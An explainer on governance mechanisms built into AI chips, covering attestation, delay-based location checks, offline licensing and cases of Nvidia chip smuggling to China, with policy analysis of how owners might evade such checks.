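# Governance mechanisms built into AI chips: what they do, how well they resist tampering, and how slowly they reach the hardware in use

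## What are hardware-enabled governance mechanisms, and why put rules in the chip?

Hardware-enabled governance mechanisms are features in an AI chip, its firmware or its enclosure that let someone other than the owner check or enforce a rule about the chip's location or use. That party could be the manufacturer, a government that licensed the export, or an inspector acting under an international agreement. AI chips here are data-centre processors built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Most of the mechanisms are still proposals, but they draw on security features that chipmakers already build into their products for other reasons.

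Chips attract interest as a place to put rules because they are easier to control than the other inputs to AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share across borders, whereas a chip is a physical object that one party can keep from another. A few companies also dominate the supply: Nvidia in design, Taiwan's TSMC in manufacturing, and the Dutch firm ASML in the machines that chip factories need. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them could have little effect on the rest of the electronics industry.

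### One chip, from power-on to attestation

Computer makers mount several AI chips, often eight, in a server with ordinary processors, memory, cooling and network links. Data centres connect thousands of these servers. O'Gara and colleagues say that training a leading model typically uses more than 100,000 H100s.

At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and a short start-up program that nobody can alter afterwards. The key is a long random number that no other chip has and that ordinary software cannot read. Together, the key and the program make up the root of trust, the part of the chip on which its other security checks depend.

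When the chip powers on, its unchangeable program runs first. It loads the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip, and checks the firmware's digital signature. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given file, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the firmware differs by even a single bit from what the manufacturer signed, the check fails and the chip does not start normally. This process, called secure boot, usually runs as a chain, in which each piece of code checks the next before starting it.

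To give evidence to an outsider, the chip also records a fingerprint of the firmware as it loads. A remote verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip combines that number with the fingerprint, signs the result with its secret key (or a second key derived from it) and sends it back. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records of genuine chips. Because the random number is new each time, an old answer can't be reused. The signed statement is called attestation, and it establishes which chip is answering and what firmware it is running.

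An ordinary attestation shows only that a chip and its firmware are genuine. It is equally valid whether the chip is in Shenzhen or Singapore, and it doesn't record what the owner has been computing. Each governance mechanism therefore has to add something to it.

Chipmakers developed these features for purposes other than governance. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives some everyday uses: Apple keeps unauthorised applications off the iPhone this way, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many online games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that cloud customers also have to worry about the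 company that runs the machine they rent, because it has privileged access to the software on the chip. The industry's answer is confidential computing, which uses hardware isolation and encryption to hide data in use from the machine's operator. The isolated area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### Four jobs for the mechanisms

The proposals put this machinery to four kinds of work.

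- **Locate.** Trusted servers exchange timed signals with a chip, and the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be.
- **License.** The chip needs a signed, expiring permission, and without a valid one it slows down or stops.
- **Measure.** The chip produces a verifiable account of some property of the work it has done, such as the amount of computation that went into a training run.
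- **Limit.** The hardware caps something that large-scale training needs, for example the number of other chips with which a chip can communicate at high speed.

Locating a chip burdens the owner least and has made the most political progress. It is the core of the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress. The other three mechanisms restrict more of what the owner may do with the machine, so the political case for them is harder to make.

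### Export controls and smuggling

These ideas moved from research into legislation because US export controls were difficult to enforce. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce imposed sweeping restrictions on the sale of AI chips to China. It tightened them a year later, when it also began to require licences for dozens of other countries that it suspected of passing chips on. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip of the same generation as the H100, and a January 2026 rule allows case-by-case licences for chips up to that level of performance. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could let through as many as a million chips. Nvidia's most powerful products remain banned. Late in 2026 the Commerce Department tightened controls again,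 saying that shipments of advanced chips to five more countries would need licences, with an exception tied to US headquarters, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) argues that export controls on AI chips are weak because neither exporters nor officials can reliably find out who holds a chip once it has left the country. Exporters check a buyer's name against an official blacklist, but a smuggler can set up a new company that isn't on the list in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it. A government that cannot tell a university in one country from a front company in another also has to restrict both. Because chips and algorithms keep improving, a given dangerous capability takes less hardware each year, so the restrictions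 have to keep widening to have the same effect.

Diversion usually starts with a legal sale. CNAS describes a case involving 2,400 AI chips in which the smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered from a reseller, and installed the machines in a local data centre for inspectors to see before shipping them to China. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen, then a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described a cheaper trick in which smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. A secret key has an advantage over a serial-number sticker here, because the chips in the substitute server hold different keys and cannot produce the right attestation. The inspector would still need to be sure that the attestation came from the machine in the room.

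Estimates of the scale of smuggling have risen as evidence has accumulated. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) reports a June 2025 estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China during 2024. Part of their evidence was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) called the data patchy and probably unreliable. The most thorough estimate to date is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures different chips by the computing power of an H100. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

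That range is wide, but there is good evidence for its lower end as a minimum. Indictments and investigative reporting already point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. The lowest figure is right only if almost every diverted chip has left a public trace, which would be very unusual for smuggling.

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a large server maker, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of US AI technology to China. They included the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw. The company was not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters. According to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026), an unnamed company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought the servers before they went on to Chinese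 customers.

The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean buyer of Nvidia systems. Nvidia says it put the firm on a block list by the summer of 2025. Shipping records show more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips going to Megaspeed over the next eight months, according to a New York Times investigation carried by Singapore's Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. The US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in late November 2026, and the Justice Department is investigating. Nobody has yet proved diversion, and Megaspeed says only that it is conducting an internal investigation.

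In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, one of them an Nvidia employee, over an alleged scheme to smuggle 74 servers worth nearly $40 million. The servers used Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and the indictment includes a text message asking the driver to bring a forklift. For most of this period Nvidia had maintained that diversion was not a real problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any, arguing that a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes and does not fit in a backpack.

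Huang gave up the claim on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He spoke of "sources of leakages" along the supply chain (Los Angeles Times, *‘I need to be more careful’*, 2026). He still denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything and said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia and its critics now agree that smuggling has occurred, but still dispute how much there has been and who knew about it.

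Better knowledge of where chips are would not prevent every way around US export controls. Until a recent change, those controls covered where a chip went but not who used it, so a data centre in Malaysia could comply fully while a customer in Shenzhen used its chips remotely. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that Washington has moved to close this gap. A location check would not detect remote use, because the chip is where it is allowed to be. Detecting it requires some information about who is using the chip or what it is computing, which is much more intrusive to collect.

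### Where the idea came from

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), one of the field's founding papers, Yonadav Shavit asked how governments could verify that nobody was training a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. He proposed that firmware on each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained. The developer would keep enough of a record to show inspectors how training had produced the snapshot, and governments would track chip sales so that no one could build up a hidden stock.

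The US government became interested in the idea through export policy. When the Commerce Department tightened its export controls in October 2023, it also asked for proposals for technical features that could limit the training of large, dangerous models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the controls. Two studies followed in January 2024. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues wrote *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, published by RAND, a US research organisation. Its subtitle, as listed in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, names the two export categories from which they hoped to win exemptions. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote the other study, *Secure, Governable Chips*.

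The design in CNAS's report centres on a security module, a hardened component on every high-performance AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware is valid and up to date and, where a rule requires it, that the chip has a current operating licence (the signed, expiring permission described above). If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from operating. The report estimated that leading firms could need anywhere from 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. It proposed starting before then with firmware updates on exported chips, followed by tamper-evident chips, on which interference leaves traces an inspector can find, and further hardening in later generations.

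CNAS also wanted to distinguish its proposal from the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency product that supposedly improved security but contained a back door through which officials could reach private data. CNAS argues that a chip can attest to a narrow fact, such as the amount of computation in a training run, without exposing the data or the model. That fairly describes what the cryptography permits, but foreign buyers may not believe it of a chip designed under American rules.

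### What hardware adds to software

Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy and one of the RAND authors, has asked what the hardware adds that software or firmware could not. Anyone proposing such a mechanism has to answer this. The term "hardware-enabled" makes the question easy to overlook, because many mechanisms described this way are programs running on existing hardware.

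Ordinary software is the weakest place for a rule because a server's owner controls what runs on it and can delete a monitoring program or feed it false information. Nvidia has said it can estimate a chip's location from the time a message takes to travel between the chip and the company's servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. That may be enough for customers who want to show they have kept their chips, but a smuggler would not run the monitoring program, or would keep the machine off the internet.

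Firmware is harder to tamper with, because secure boot rejects any version that the manufacturer has not signed. It can also use the secret key to tie a statement to a particular chip. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, points out that Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the key needed for location checks. But firmware has flaws, and an owner who keeps chips offline can keep running a flawed version after the manufacturer has released a fix. A signature also cannot stop someone from opening the chip's package and trying to extract the key.

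New hardware can solve some of these problems. The kind of security module CNAS proposes forces the owner to update, because a chip that isn't up to date does not run. O'Gara and colleagues list other useful components, including counters that only go up, secure meters and protected memory, without which an owner could reset a licence and reuse it. Physical protection around the key matters most, and an update cannot add it.

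The answer to Heim's question depends on the chip's owner. If the owner benefits from proving that he has followed the rules, firmware on today's chips may achieve most of what new chips would, at a small fraction of the cost. Almost the only reason to design new chips is to constrain owners who intend to cheat.

### The owner as adversary

Most computer security assumes that the owner of a machine wants it to be secure and will help protect it from thieves and remote hackers by locking the door, installing updates and calling for help when something looks wrong. A chip with built-in governance mechanisms has to be protected from its owner, who can keep it in their own building for years. The owner can disconnect it from the network, measure it with laboratory equipment, and destroy a few chips to learn how to defeat the rest.

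iPhones and online games are partial precedents, because there too the manufacturer defends a device against the person holding it. The stakes are much higher for AI chips, though. Defeating a game's protection lets a player cheat, while the servers in the Taiwanese case were worth roughly half a million dollars each, and the final buyer may have a government behind it. CNAS concedes that commercial versions of the technology are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and O'Gara and colleagues say that the protection may have to hold against states.

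How much protection a chip needs depends on what its owner is willing to do openly, and CNAS divides the cases into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. In the minimal case, such as a cloud company in a friendly country, the owner has little reason to attack its own chips and much to lose from being caught. Tamper-evident chips can deter a covert adversary, who would cheat only in secret, provided that inspectors visit from time to time. They do not deter an open adversary, such as an owner who has smuggled chips into a country inspectors cannot enter, so those chips have to resist the attack itself for as long as their computing power is worth having.

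## How can a chip prove where it is?

The most promising way to check a chip's location is delay-based location verification, which adds to ordinary attestation a measurement of how long the chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. The owner can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows.

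The check needs a landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known location. It then has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, called a challenge, and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops its clock when the signature arrives, and checks that it came from the right chip.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

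As in ordinary attestation, the fresh number and the signature stop the owner from answering with a stored reply or a different machine. Putting a computer beside the landmark to forward each challenge to a chip overseas doesn't help the owner, because the message still has to travel to the chip and back. A virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer's internet address appear to be in another country, makes the trip longer.

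### From milliseconds to kilometres

The formula for the distance is

d ≤ v × t / 2

where d is the distance between the landmark and the chip, v is the fastest speed at which the signal could travel, and t is the round-trip time. Dividing by two accounts for the signal going there and back.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km away. Using the vacuum speed of 300,000 km per second raises the limit to 1,500 km. The measured round trip also includes the time the chip spends computing its signature, so a slow chip looks further away than it is. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the vacuum limit.

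The fibre figure is safe only if the signal went through fibre. Radio and laser links carry signals at close to the vacuum speed, so an owner with a fast enough link could make a chip 1,200 km away pass for one within 1,000 km. A cautious verifier therefore uses the vacuum figure, which no signal can beat, but the check then clears fewer honest owners. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried the vacuum figure on real internet delays. Its paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that the check might fail to clear a correctly located chip more than half the time.

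Their worked example involves two chips sold to Japanese companies and a landmark in Osaka. The first chip is in Tokyo, and the round trip between it and the landmark takes 9.33 milliseconds. At the fibre speed, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. The second chip was resold by its buyer to a company in Shanghai. Its round trip takes 48.48 milliseconds, so it could be up to 4,848 km away. This doesn't rule out China, so a regulator would have reason to investigate.

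If the calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the Tokyo chip grows to about 1,400 km. Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the check can no longer rule out Shanghai, even for a chip that really is in Tokyo. A landmark in Tokyo would fix this. Security against the fastest possible link therefore requires more landmarks, placed closer to the chips.

### Why a slow answer proves little

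A long delay doesn't show that a chip is far away, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route and often waits in queues. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering about 11,050 km instead of 7,500. Round trips between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than those between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. No two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so if the signal is assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a round trip longer than about 134 milliseconds doesn't rule out any location on Earth.

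Response delay can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but not that it is inside. This is enough for export controls if regulators treat a slow response as a reason to investigate rather than as grounds for automatic punishment.

Repeating measurements helps distinguish chips whose reported location is true from suspicious ones. An undated implementation plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven academics, proposes that each landmark take about 20 consecutive measurements and keep only the shortest. Congestion can lengthen a round trip but can't shorten it below the physical minimum, so the shortest time gives the tightest valid limit on the chip's distance from the landmark. The plan would flag a chip only if the suspicious pattern lasted for hours or days.

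How close a landmark must be to a chip depends on how near restricted territory is. A landmark can show that a chip is outside restricted territory only if the distance limit is smaller than the distance from the landmark to the nearest such territory. If that territory is 600 km away, the chip's answer has to arrive within 4 milliseconds, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. At 100 km, roughly the distance from Gdansk in Poland to the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, the limit is 0.67 milliseconds, and the chip could use all of that just to sign its answer. IAPS thinks that a few landmarks each would be enough for the Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, while much of East Asia would need one for each major city. It estimates that the whole world would need several dozen at most.

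### Estimating where the chip actually is

A regulator may want to know where a chip is, not only that it is outside a forbidden country. Each landmark's distance limit defines a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. With the strict physical limits, that area is usually too large to be of much use. Most methods therefore estimate the maximum distance with a statistical rule instead of the physical formula. In the implementation plan's version, landmarks time messages to one another and fit a curve that gives an estimated maximum distance for each delay, set so that about 95% of the observed distances fall below it.

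The statistical rule is much more precise than the plain formula. The plan cites a study that located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and another that did about as well in the United States with 450. But the statistical rule is easier to cheat, because it assumes that the chip's connection is about as slow as everyone else's. An owner could make the chip seem closer to a landmark than it is by leasing dark fibre (unused optical cable), which avoids the usual queues and detours. IAPS guesses that a single strand costs between $100 and $1,500 per mile per month, which is little compared with the price of a large cluster. Dark fibre doesn't help an owner cheat the plain formula, because light travels through it no faster than the formula already assumes.

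Adding delay can also mislead a system that estimates positions. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which researchers shifted a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. O'Gara and colleagues offer a simple defence for export controls, in which the regulator treats a chip as if it might be in a restricted country whenever its answers are too slow to rule that out.

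The landmarks need protection too, because an attacker who takes one over can falsify the times it reports. IAPS cites work in which control of a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 km. Some methods tolerate compromised landmarks, but only if enough uncompromised ones remain to outweigh them.

### GPS, networks, neighbours and inspectors

GPS is accurate to about 3 metres in good conditions, but its signals are too weak to be received reliably inside a data centre full of metal and electrical noise. Ordinary civilian GPS signals are also easy to fake because they are unencrypted. IAPS cites one demonstration that used equipment costing about $200, and another in which University of Texas researchers steered a yacht off course without its instruments showing a problem. The chip's owner has the best opportunity to fake the signals, since the antenna is in the owner's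 building.

Some newer satellite services, including one on Europe's Galileo system, authenticate their signals. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using these signals to supplement timed messages at data centres near a restricted border. The owner would have to install an antenna, and the chip might need a secure clock nearby to stop anyone from replaying genuine signals recorded earlier.

Network-topology methods locate a machine from its digital surroundings, such as its internet address or the Wi-Fi routers and phone masts within range. They can be accurate to between 50 and 500 metres, but the owner controls much of the evidence. One researcher faked such evidence for less than $120, according to IAPS. It is better used to cross-check a claimed location. For example, if the recorded path of a message runs through Hong Kong, a claim that the chip is in Malaysia needs further checking.

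Neighbouring machines could also monitor each other. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a version from Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida, a co-founder of the security company Caspia Technologies. Each system regularly contacts the ones around it, and the others detect if one is taken away. This reveals less about the customer, because it shows only that the machines are still together. It would suit a data centre operator worried about losing a few servers at a time. It would not detect a smuggler who moved the whole group together or diverted the chips before installation, because neither requires separating the machines.

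On-site audits can establish who runs the building and whether the machines are in use, which no signal can do, but they are slow and expensive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, had a single export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, and such inspections have historically covered less than 1% of goods. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that an owner can fool inspectors by moving the real servers elsewhere and showing them non-working replicas. Attestation would detect both these replicas and copied serial numbers.

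The methods work better together. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report for IAPS, Avellar (2026) suggests using timed messages as the first check, then sending inspectors or asking for a live video tour when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, and an owner could now generate a convincing feed with AI. For an agency with as few inspectors as BIS, automatic checks mainly help by narrowing down where to send them.

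### What it would cost

Transformer reports that the basic exchange worked in a demonstration on existing Nvidia H100 chips, with servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, as landmarks. This suggests that a verifier could rent landmarks instead of building a network. The demonstration is much weaker evidence that the check would hold up against an owner trying to defeat it.

Most AI chips can't connect to the internet directly, so the server's ordinary processor has to pass messages for them. The implementation plan therefore requires that this processor be able to relay the chip's signed answers but not produce them. The owner also has to open the firewall to the landmarks, since many data centres block unexpected traffic from outside.

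IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It roughly calculated that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 initially, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year. Fifty servers would then cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years, so the estimate of less than $1 million is plausible if several dozen servers are enough. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is much higher. It assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

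The upper ends of the two cost estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, and much of the gap comes from the number of landmarks. Neither estimate is large for this industry. A year of the most expensive version would cost about 0.5% of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro smuggling case.

Estimates of the time needed also vary. Avellar includes delay-based checks among the measures that could be in place in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates their feasibility as high but allows two to four years. The difference is probably partly due to purpose. An exporter trying to spot suspicious customers can start with an imperfect system, whereas rival governments relying on the same check to police a treaty would want much more confidence in it.

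### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The nearest thing to a location check in commercial use is Nvidia's software, which estimates a chip's location from message delays. News reports revealed it in December 2025, before its release. TRT World attributed the account to an Nvidia official, and TechInformed, relaying a Reuters report, compared the method to other internet-based geolocation services. Nvidia presented the product mainly as a way to keep expensive machines running well. It stressed that customers would choose whether to install the software, and that its chips contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors.

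The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, is a small program that a data-centre operator installs on each server. It collects readings such as temperature, power use and hardware errors, and sends them to a cloud service where the operator can see them on a dashboard. It cannot change the server's settings. Nvidia offers it free and publishes the source code so that customers can check what it collects.

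Fleet Intelligence can also run attestation on each chip, daily or on request, with an Nvidia service as the verifier. Attestation works only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. Owners of older Hopper chips, such as the H100, can use the monitoring but not the attestation.

How the product determines location is less clear. Nvidia's technical description covers attestation in detail but does not mention timing messages to landmarks. It says the dashboard groups machines by the physical or cloud location where the customer enrolled them. Before the launch, Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia had not formally confirmed that the software could determine a chip's location.

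Enforcement depends heavily on how the service determines a chip's location. If Nvidia's servers time how long each chip takes to return a signed answer, an owner would have to break the chip's security to make a distant chip appear nearby. If the service relies on an internet address or on what the operator typed in at enrolment, an owner could give a false location, and attestation alone would not detect it.

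On 30 November 2026, days before Jensen Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool will verify which chips these companies have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* noted that Nvidia had not disclosed how it would enforce the rules or what the penalties for non-compliance would be.

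Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about as many as a developer might use to train a single leading model, so most of Nvidia's chips are still not covered. The early users are also a poor sample for judging how well the tool works against smuggling, because a company that intended to divert its chips had good reason not to install it while it was optional.

A missing report gives a regulator a reason to ask questions if every chip in a shipment is required to report, whereas under voluntary installation the chip may simply belong to a customer who didn't want the software. To help regulators follow up on missing reports, IAPS recommends a central registry of chips, owners and expected locations. The registry would also make it harder to fake a location convincingly, because the false location would have to match the one on record.

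### What a location check misses

A chip can't respond to a location check while it is in a box. Avellar points out that delay-based checks offer limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, when many diversions could take place. A regulator could reduce this gap by setting a deadline for each chip's first report after delivery. A missed deadline would reveal that a shipment had gone missing, but perhaps only weeks after it had crossed a border.

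Remote use is a different problem because the chip never leaves its permitted country. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an argument against the Chip Security Act, Joseph Hoefer (2025) notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location data can't tell these cases apart. Nvidia says it is implementing new Commerce Department rules on remote access, but enforcing them depends on knowing who the customer is rather than where the chip is.

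Hoefer also claims that an owner can easily route location messages through proxy networks or disable them. He is right about proxies for systems that look up an internet address, but wrong for signed and timed messages, because a proxy adds delay and can only make the chip look further away. He is also right that owners can disable the messages, and better timing can't prevent that.

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says a delay-based check would reveal nothing about what a customer is doing with a chip, or even exactly where it is. Because it reveals so little, the check is useless against remote access but easier for honest customers to accept.

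The most serious technical weakness is that an owner could extract a chip's secret key and load it onto another device near the landmark. That device could answer every challenge quickly and correctly, so the landmark would measure the distance to it rather than to the chip. How hard this is depends on how well the key is physically protected and whether the owner has to repeat the work for every chip.

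*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying chips by measurable features of their hardware instead of by a stored key. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip Nvidia makes for AI.) The prototype recognised individual chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. With this method, a copied key would no longer be enough to impersonate a chip. But the method would have to work just as well on millions of chips, and someone would need to show that an attacker couldn't record a chip's fingerprint and imitate it with another machine.

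An owner can also avoid the check without attacking the key, by unplugging the network cable. Some honest owners will do this too, because isolating a data centre from the internet is a common way to protect valuable models and data. O'Gara and colleagues list this conflict between isolation and location checks among the problems still to solve. A regulator can investigate a chip that stops responding if it knows where to look and the host country lets inspectors in, but a smuggled chip in China will keep computing in the meantime. To prevent that, the chip would have to slow down or stop after too long without a successful check.

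## How can a chip refuse to run without permission?

A designer can build a chip to stop by default and run only while it has a current operating licence. This enforces a rule even on a chip that nobody can reach. Engineers call it a deadman's switch, after the handle that brakes a train when the driver lets go. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, considers it necessary because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place.

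Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip itself doesn't need a network connection. Its owner can email the request to the licensor or carry it out of the building on a storage device. A data centre that isolates its machines from the internet could therefore use licences, even though it couldn't answer a timed location check.

### How the exchange works

A basic version has five steps:

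1. The chip generates a fresh random number, and the owner passes it to the licensor.
2. If the licensor approves, it signs the number together with an allowance of time or operations.
3. The chip checks the signature against the licensor's public key, and checks that the number is the one it has just generated.
4. The chip adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

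Each step depends on something that the owner must not be able to alter or copy.

| What the chip needs | What the owner could do without it |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable random numbers | Reuse an old licence when its number comes up again |
| A protected copy of the licensor's public key | Install a different key and sign their own licences |
| A secret key unique to the chip | Request a licence in another chip's name |
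| A meter that the owner can't reset | Restore a spent allowance |
| A link between the meter and something every computation needs | Run work that bypasses the check |
| A trusted clock | Save up licences and use them after approval has ended |

A licence can also work without the random number. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes licences that each contain a serial number and the identity of the chip they are for. The chip stores the highest serial number it has used and rejects any licence whose number isn't higher. The licensor can then issue several licences in advance, without waiting for a request.

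This version needs a monotonic counter, a memory whose value can only go up and is not lost when the power is cut. If an owner could restore an earlier value, the chip would accept old licences again. O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning one microscopic fuse for each licence. The chip also has to record a licence as used before it adds the allowance. Otherwise the owner could cut the power between the two steps and use the same licence again.

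Designers could meter energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to and from memory, among other things. Petrie chose clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. Cycle counts don't show whether a chip is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather, but they are enough if the only aim is to switch chips on or off. Today's chips already count many of these quantities, but users can reset the counters, so a licensing scheme would need more secure ones.

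A licence doesn't show where a chip is. The owner passes the messages between the chip and the licensor, so a shell company in Malaysia could keep requesting licences for chips it had already shipped to China. It would have to keep making false applications, and the licensor could cut it off as soon as an inspection found the chips missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes an automatic alternative from the researchers behind the IAPS location study. This method, region locking, disables a chip that can't verify its location.

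### Renewing licences for a large cluster

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip that runs at 2 billion cycles per second uses them up in

10^15 / (2 × 10^9) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days.

A cluster of 100,000 such chips running continuously would need about 17,300 licences a day, or 12 a minute. One ordinary server could easily sign that many. Deciding who should get licences takes more work, but the licensor can decide once for each customer and let software sign each licence.

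The size of the allowance also determines how quickly a refusal to renew takes effect. If renewals are spread evenly over time and the licensor stops signing, chips stop running at a steady rate, the last after 5.8 days. Stored licences extend this period. To limit stockpiling, a regulator could require attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. A trusted clock would allow a stricter limit, because each licence could then carry an expiry date.

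### A security module on each chip

CNAS proposes a security module that checks the firmware and the licence. Either the manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence, which CNAS compares to the product keys that unlock commercial software.

Combining the two checks makes the system easier to repair, because the module can require owners to install a fix if researchers find a way around the meter. But an attacker who defeats the module has defeated the whole scheme on that chip.

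### A version in firmware

Petrie's 2024 design uses security features that many chips already have, so it avoids the hardware development that CNAS's module would need. After secure boot, the firmware looks for a valid, unused licence in the chip's memory. If it finds one, it records the serial number, adds the allowance and lets the chip run. If not, it reports an error, and the chip does no computation until the owner supplies a licence. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

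According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 accepts only signed firmware and can block a return to older versions. Blocking old versions requires a small amount of protected memory, which a licence counter could share. Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits may be unused. If each licence permanently uses one bit, licences would have to cover at least 18 days each for 100 bits to last five years. Licences of 5.8 days would need about 315 bits over the same period. When the protected memory is too small, the design instead uses a new random number each time the chip starts.

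Like any firmware, the licence check is vulnerable to flaws in signed versions and to physical attacks on the chip. Petrie argues that physical attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. If so, the firmware design would be useful against smugglers who want working chips in bulk, but less useful against a laboratory that needs only a few.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

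Petrie's 2025 design tries to remove the single point of failure by scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, through the chip. Each block runs the licence exchange separately and controls a simple function the chip needs, such as part of its addition circuitry or a switch that routes data. If a block's allowance runs out, that function stops and the chip's results become faulty. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to bypass most or all of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

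A block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so the main design needs no protected memory to prevent licence reuse. The licensor's public key is built into the circuit, so nobody can replace it after manufacture. The blocks hold no secrets for an attacker to extract, but this also means a block's random number doesn't identify the chip. A licensor who wants to know which chip is making the request would still need ordinary attestation, which depends on a single secret key.

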